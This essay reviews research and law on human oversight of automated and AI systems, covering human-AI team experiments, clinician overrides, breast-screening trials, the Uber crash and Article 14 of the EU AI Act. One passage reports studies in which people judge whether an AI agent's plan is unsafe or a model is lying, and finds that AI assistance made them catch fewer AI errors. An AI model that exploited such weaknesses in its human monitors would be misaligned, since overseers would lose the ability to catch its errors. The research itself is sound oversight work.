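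Information from separate sources can be far more informative together than apart. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly suspect the disease in 1 per cent of healthy people. If the only opinion available is positive, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If both are positive and rest on separate evidence, the chance is 83 per cent.

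A person and a machine may also make different errors, and an employer can then give each the kind of case it handles better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of its tests of detecting deception, people were better at recognising attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats. A company could therefore let an employee decide whether an email asking for an urgent payment is a trick, and let the program decide whether an attachment contains harmful code. This works only if someone can tell which kind of case it is before knowing the answer.

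### What experiments found up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and people did with AI. The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

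| Comparison | Average *g* | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the stronger of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

An employer who compares staff with and without AI will usually see an improvement, even where the AI would have done better alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. In an experiment of the same design on identifying birds, people with an AI did better than either alone. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

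In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This would explain the results for both the birds and the reviews. It also supports Bainbridge's argument, because the people who most needed to recognise the AI's mistakes were the worst at it. Two common remedies, explaining the AI's output and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

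These experiments tested joint decisions, in which the person looked at a case and considered the AI's view of it. They didn't test someone who watches a machine for hours and rarely has to act, so the measured losses don't include any caused by wandering attention. Results also varied widely, and chance accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation, so the average of −0.54 is a poor prediction for any particular job.

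Margondai and colleagues add that most of the experiments used simple classification programs that predate the latest language models. They cite a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4, a more capable model, produced much the same pattern. Physicians' median diagnostic reasoning score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, giving people and AI separate parts of the task, as designers would in dynamic and complementary allocation. Their average effect was +0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task avoids the losses.

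### Clinicians who decided first

Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI and two used a real one. Because the clinicians answered first, one can count how often they kept a right or a wrong answer when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Clinicians' first answers right | AI right | Final decisions right | Kept a right answer against a wrong AI | Kept a wrong answer against a right AI |
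|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Campagner and colleagues proved a condition that is essentially the override calculation in another form. If the AI is more accurate and the clinician never rejects an answer they both gave, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if the clinician keeps more right answers than wrong ones when the two disagree. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate, clinicians kept more wrong answers than right ones, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In the other three, the clinicians were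 slightly more accurate than the AI at first, and their final decisions were more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own initial ones. The largest gain came from the smallest study, in which seven orthopaedic doctors judged 12 X-rays.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the clinicians deferred to the AI too little. In those four studies, clinicians who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI at least 84 per cent of the time, so the AI had not stopped them from disagreeing. But clinicians also kept between 59 and 84 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, which is why they fell short.

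Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people decide before they see the machine's answer, but this may preserve their mistakes as well as their useful disagreements.

### Recent models and the errors people stop correcting

Two studies from 2026, by overlapping teams, used newer language models and tasks closer to the work of overseeing AI. Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. The AI was right on 68.9 per cent of the 952 questions in the main test, and the most common human answer was right on 49.9 per cent.

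People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could not have improved on the AI alone by much more than that. Xu and colleagues tried several rules that chose an answer according to how confident the AI and the people were. The best rule scored 69.3 per cent, about four more correct answers than the AI alone gave. The study was far too small to show that such a slight gain was real.

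Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. People answered 38.3 per cent of these correctly when they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, compared with 28.4 per cent without this help. The AI alone scored 37.7 per cent. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

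Another kind of help, splitting each question into smaller ones, worked well for long texts but did not help people detect deception. For instance, when people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the smaller questions were about gardening rather than the AI's behavior.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 items and 416 raters in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for the AI, so people were almost as accurate as the AI. The most common answer of three unaided people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, against 65.3 per cent for Sonnet, a model from Anthropic.

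The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. These figures are the two sides of the override condition, *e* × *d* and (1 − *e*) × *f*. Always using the people's answer would make accuracy 2.8 points lower than Sonnet's alone, while always choosing the correct answer when only one of them was right would raise it to 78 per cent.

Shi and colleagues then gave people one of two kinds of help. Some saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with short reasons. For others, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high.

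| Share of items people got right | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the AI got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, and an employer who looked only at that figure would miss the drop in corrections. With Sonnet's help, people's useful disagreements fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent of items and their harmful ones from 15.5 to about 11. They disagreed less but were no better at choosing when to disagree. In one test, their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with Sonnet's help and 84.9 with Gemini's.

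Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes. The raters in both studies were members of the public, and experts might be harder to mislead. But the drop is large, and it appeared with both models and both kinds of help.

Shi and colleagues also tried to pick the better answer automatically, in 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. With the best rule for each combination, the result was still on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. The AI's confidence did not predict its errors well enough. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 per cent of the time. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the equivalent figure for GPT-5-mini was about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

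One result supports keeping people involved. Sonnet and Gemini tended to be wrong about the same items more than either model and the people did. Someone who always picked the better of the two models' answers would have been right on 74.9 per cent of the test items, compared with at least 78 per cent when picking between one model's answer and the people's. A person can therefore give a more useful second opinion than another AI, if someone finds a way to tell when the person is right.

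### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misuse good advice by forgetting where it came from. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia from an X-ray, and a program that has read the same X-ray agrees. She may feel much surer, although both opinions rest on the same evidence. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of how it affects a person who works with AI.

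In the model, person and machine each see some of the clues in a common pool. The person combines the machine's opinion with her own as if they had no clues in common. Let *λ* be the share of the machine's clues that she already has, *h* the precision of her own information, and *p* the precision of what anyone would know before seeing any clues. She and the machine can together beat both the person alone and the machine alone only if

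*λ* < 1/2 + *h* / (2(*p* + *h*))

If *h* and *p* are equal, the limit is three-quarters. When she already has more of the machine's clues than the limit, taking the machine's advice never gives the best result, and whichever of the two has better information should decide alone.

Below the limit, the outcome also depends on how good the machine is. Suppose again that *h* and *p* are equal. By Amin and colleagues' formulas, if the machine shares 30 per cent of its clues with the person, the two together do best until its information is about 2.2 times as precise as hers. Beyond that, the harm from her double counting outweighs the benefit of her extra clues, so the machine should decide alone. At 60 per cent, the combination is best only while the machine's information is between 0.4 and 1.2 times as precise as hers. If the machine is below that range, she does worse with it than she would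 alone.

This fits the finding that people tend to lower the accuracy of AI that is better than they are. But in the model, a person who knew exactly which clues she shared with the machine would never do worse with it than alone, and the clues only she had would still improve its answer, however good it was. Her weaker judgement matters only because she combines the two opinions badly. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the user already knows.

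Amin and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they did not measure *λ* for any real job. They also assume that the person knows how reliable the machine is, but a monitor who rarely sees it fail may not know this. There is some evidence that people make the mistake. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described by Margondai and colleagues, radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. They made a second mistake by giving those predictions too little weight.

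### Two ways to use AI in breast screening

Radiologists who examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) can use AI to provide an assessment of each image or to help decide how many radiologists should look at it.

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An AI that is seldom wrong could still help radiologists on average.

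MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national screening programme, used AI mainly to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that, in the AI-supported group, the program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

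The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting them is a better test than counting the cancers that screening finds, because some of those would never have caused harm.

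| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other figures come from Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers against 93. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but not that it was better. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

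This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, but it doesn't answer Bainbridge's question directly. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists made the readings more or less accurate than the program's own. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so its advice may have helped as well as its allocation of the work.

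The override calculation shows why allocation could help even a weaker judge. The machine in that example makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If it can mark 1,000 cases as doubtful, including 120 of its errors, the monitor can check only those. If she still corrects 40 per cent of the errors and spoils 1 per cent of the correct decisions, she corrects 48 errors and introduces about 9. This is a net reduction of about 39 errors, whereas checking all the cases added 18.

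This depends on the machine marking the right cases, and the language models in the 2026 studies were poor at recognising their own errors. The monitor also never sees the other 80 errors. The Swedish trial avoided this by having a radiologist look at every mammogram, and a hospital might want a radiologist to do that for reasons other than accuracy.

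## Whether a person is needed for reasons other than accuracy

A hospital might find that its program reads mammograms better alone than with a radiologist's help, and still want a radiologist to sign each report. If the program misses a cancer, somebody has to be accountable. The patient may feel she is owed a doctor's decision. The law may require a doctor, or the public may insist on one, whatever the error rates are. The radiologist may also value the work, which she trained for years to do.

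None of these reasons requires her to be more accurate than the program, but having her watch it and step in when it seems wrong satisfies some of them much better than others.

### Gates and switches

Companies often promise a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop" without explaining what that person does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by the person's causal role in the decision. Her involvement is *constitutive* if the process can't produce a decision without her. It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by itself and she can only stop, change or overrule them. They compare constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch.

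On the ten-level scale of automation, one level requires the person's approval before the computer acts, while the next only gives her time to object. If she falls asleep, the computer does nothing at the first of these levels but goes ahead at the second.

The monitor-only role is corrective. Someone who reviews a system's logs every week and adjusts its settings, or who sets limits before it starts, also has a corrective role, but can't change a decision while the system is making it. One person can also be required to approve some decisions and be able to overrule others. For example, a driver might have to confirm every lane change, while the car chooses the route unless she overrules it.

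Baum and Laux's distinction is about what produces a decision, not what makes it legitimate. A clerk who must press "approve" on every benefit claim is a gate even if she reads none of them. The law can require more than a gate. A prison sentence is valid only if a judge passes it, and we expect the judge to have considered the case.

### Somebody to answer for the outcome

A monitor seems the obvious person to hold responsible for a failure, because she was there and could have intervened. The danger is that she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the machine's reputation and the people who built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

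The usual test case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Uber's experimental system was driving, and the operator behind the wheel was there only to watch the road and act in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. She was looking at her phone, and police said she was watching the television show *The Voice* on it.

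Investigators found that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and avoid her, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. Drivers in simulators need about that long to take over, usually after a warning, and this operator would have had to notice the danger herself. Still, the investigators considered the crash avoidable.

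The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate means of dealing with their automation complacency. The board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

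Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019, they said that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

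Elish's term only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez did not do the one thing her job required, so she seems to deserve some blame, and the NTSB also criticised Uber publicly and at length. But she alone faced a criminal penalty, though she had not designed the car, assessed its risks or decided how the company would keep its operators attentive. A clearer example would be a monitor blamed for a crash after watching the road for hours and glancing away for three seconds.

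It is fair to hold the monitor of a self-driving car responsible for whether she watched, but not for the car's failure to avoid a pedestrian or the decision to rely on a monitor to make up for such failures. Managers and engineers can answer for both without sitting in the car. The need to hold somebody responsible is therefore a poor reason to employ a monitor, and having one may make it easier for managers and engineers to avoid blame.

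*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research suggesting that automation can weaken operators' sense of control and responsibility. So when a company employs someone to take responsibility for an automated system, the job itself may make her feel less responsible.

### A decision by a person

Suppose a program stops a man's housing benefit because he missed an appointment while he was in hospital. He wants somebody to listen to his reason and decide whether it matters, and he would have a complaint even if the program were right about most people who miss appointments. Green draws on Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethical questions or on the details of a case. Other studies Green cites found that people consider decisions by algorithms less fair and find being evaluated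 by an algorithm dehumanising.

This doesn't mean everyone is owed a human decision about everything. Green also cites Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to one. If the man's benefit is wrong because of an arithmetic error, he probably just wants the correct amount, and a computer is the better choice for calculating it.

If a claimant is owed a human decision, someone who only monitors the program can't provide it. She might watch it handle thousands of claims and stop a few refusals, but no person would have considered the rest. Even if she caught every mistake, the other claimants would have received accurate decisions from a machine. They could get a human decision only if a person took part in deciding each case and actually thought about it.

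European data protection law partly does this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux think the natural reading is that a person must be part of the decision process. The wording alone would let an organisation comply by adding someone who approves everything, but the British data protection regulator says, in guidance that Green quotes, that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rule by having an employee act on the score.

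The Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed this question for criminal sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have passed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and a score that may change one helps to determine how long someone spends in prison.

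Green's dilemma is less strict than it looks, since a judge could let the score sway her in close cases and still decide every case herself. His second argument is harder to answer. In simulated decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider, and people don't seem to notice this shift in themselves.

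Baum and Laux also distinguish between two kinds of arrangement. In some, a person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. In others, the machine is part of how the person thinks, as when a surgeon's view of the patient includes computer-generated images of structures under the skin. Their example of independent judgement is a judge with a risk score. If Green is right, the judge is less independent than they suppose. The defendant still gets a human decision, but the program has helped determine what that decision is about.

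Many laws instead offer human review after the event. Twelve of the laws Green examined give people an explicit right to request it. A reviewer's job is in some respects easier than a monitor's. She has a single case to examine, she can use the complaint to see where to look, and she doesn't need to stay alert for something that almost never happens. But someone whose benefit has stopped has to know that he can ask for a review, and he may be short of money until he gets an answer. Green also doubts that reviewers are good at identifying an algorithm's wrong decisions.

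### What Article 14 requires

Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human in them. This is not always true, since Waymo's passengers ride without a driver, but protesters against government algorithms have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Legislators have responded with rules, the best known being Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

The article covers *high-risk* systems. These include some that organisations use in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and some that are built into products already covered by EU safety law. Their *providers*, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the overseer be able, as far as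 is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

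The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement comes from Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

A monitor can satisfy these rules, since none of them requires her to approve each decision. Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight is corrective by its nature. On their account, a clerk who must approve every decision counts as an overseer only if she is also prepared and able to step in when something goes wrong. The article itself contains one exception to the corrective approach. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement in policing, migration,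 border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and a false match in these areas could do a great deal of harm.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. The provider must only supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the bias, and doesn't have to show that they resist it. A line on the screen saying "Don't rely on this result alone" might meet this requirement, but training alone doesn't remove the bias.

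*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how the Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer. It argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. Suppose a provider builds a well-designed program for assessing job applications, and an employer gives one person 400 assessments a day to check. The provider can't do much about her workload. The employer has to give her "necessary support", but a regulator would have to decide whether that means fewer applications.

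None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

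The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but they may narrow its scope. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page allows the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for systems in certain regulated products, but only where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The amendments also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Employers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, although overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

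### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found three kinds of rule.

| What the policy does | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 | Adding a token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stresses that people keep their discretion | 14 | People often use it to overrule algorithms in harmful ways |
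| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines this precisely, and the usual remedies don't reliably work |

Most of his evidence for the objections concerns missed errors and bad overrides, but he also considers fairness. American judges often reject a program's advice to release a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score, which adds a second bias to the one their discretion was supposed to correct.

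Some guidance could even encourage bad overrides. Green found official guidance that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. An official who oversees a very accurate program would then have to disagree with it regularly to show that she was using her own judgment, and most of her disagreements would be mistakes.

His more original claim is that oversight rules do harm even apart from these failures. They reassure the public about systems that nobody should be using, and move blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers. When critics complained, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion".

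Green's main example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If so, officers would have to reject 24 matches for every one they accepted. The officers should have investigated this match better, but someone more senior chose to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

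Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) define *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, as mentioning a human to make a system look good without disclosing its drawbacks. In *Humanwashing*, they trace the phrase "human in the loop" to remote-control systems like those Sheridan described, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can be part of the loop. A program that assesses loan applications usually has no such loop, since information goes in and a decision comes out. So a customer can't tell from the phrase what the person sees, when she can intervene or whether it makes any difference. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking for evidence of the person's effect. Their argument is about language, and they don't count how many companies make empty claims.

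Green would still allow human oversight and some algorithms, but under his proposal for *institutional oversight*, a government agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. He would prohibit some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions more or less alone, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In cases between these, people should keep deciding without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

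If the agency wants a person to oversee the algorithm, it would also have to show that a person can do so. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would do the job, and continued monitoring once the system is in use. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council agrees.

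The best defense of rules like Article 14 against Green is that they demand more than a person's presence. Baum and Laux read "effectively overseen" to mean that the overseer must be prepared and able to intervene. If experiments show that the overseer can't catch the system's errors, the provider has broken the rule, and Green's evidence becomes a reason to enforce it. Approval in advance also can't deal with a fault that appears two years later in a single case, when somebody needs the authority to stop the system. And overseers sometimes succeed. Green himself mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

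This answer works only if someone checks that the overseer does her job. Article 14 lists what she must be able to do but doesn't require anyone to test whether she does it. Baum and Laux admit that it is very hard to say how much risk an overseer must remove when nobody has defined "safe enough". Vasquez would have formally met much of Article 14's list, because she had a steering wheel and a brake pedal and could override the system and stop it.

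Better oversight also doesn't answer one of Green's objections. If a system is unjust because it watches people who should be left alone, an excellent overseer makes it more accurate and harder to oppose. People who think the system is acceptable won't be persuaded by this, but their disagreement with Green is about surveillance, and no rule about overseers can settle it. Green's proposal at least requires an agency to debate that disagreement publicly before it buys the system. The proposal could also work alongside Article 14, with the agency testing its overseers on planted errors before the system handles real cases.

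### What monitoring does to the worker

The worker's own interests usually get the least attention. Bainbridge thought monitoring combined boredom with heavy responsibility, but she had little systematic evidence of how it affected workers. Her remarks about status and pay are observations, and her story of the night-shift operators is about one plant.

Bainbridge cited a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, who looked for links between the design of control systems and how operators felt. In her simplified summary, operators reported less stress and better health when the process was complex but controllable and the information about it fitted together. They reported more stress and worse health when the process changed fast and they often had to take actions they couldn't carry out directly from their controls. They felt a greater sense of achievement when the process was controllable,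 the controls were well designed and their activities were varied.

The study counted a process as controllable whether a person or a good automatic system controlled it, so it does not show that automation as such is bad for operators. A reliable controller may spare its operator a lot of stress. But an operator who only monitors has little variety in her work, so she may lack the sense of achievement even if she is healthy. These are only correlations, and operators who are already healthy and content may get the better jobs. Bainbridge added that employers who aren't persuaded by the human argument have a financial reason to care, because stress leads to errors, and poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absence.

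The air traffic controllers resented the program that took over their landing sequence, which suggests that the problem has persisted since the control rooms of the 1970s. Much less is known about people who supervise AI in offices. Wilson and colleagues propose to survey them and observe them at work to find out how often they override the AI and how they see their role.

Benefit to the worker is a weak reason for creating a monitoring job. A radiologist who loves reading scans doesn't get what she wants by watching a program read them. She may prefer monitoring to unemployment, particularly if it pays well, but then she values the wage and would probably take a more interesting job at the same pay.

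An employer who needs an overseer for legal reasons could let her decide some of the cases herself, which would make the job more varied and keep her in practice. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process knows it well but may become too involved to criticise it, especially if stopping it means admitting her own mistake. They suggest having somebody else review the overall pattern of decisions. That reviewer doesn't have to watch a screen all day, and she can question how the employer set up the job as well as how the overseer did it.
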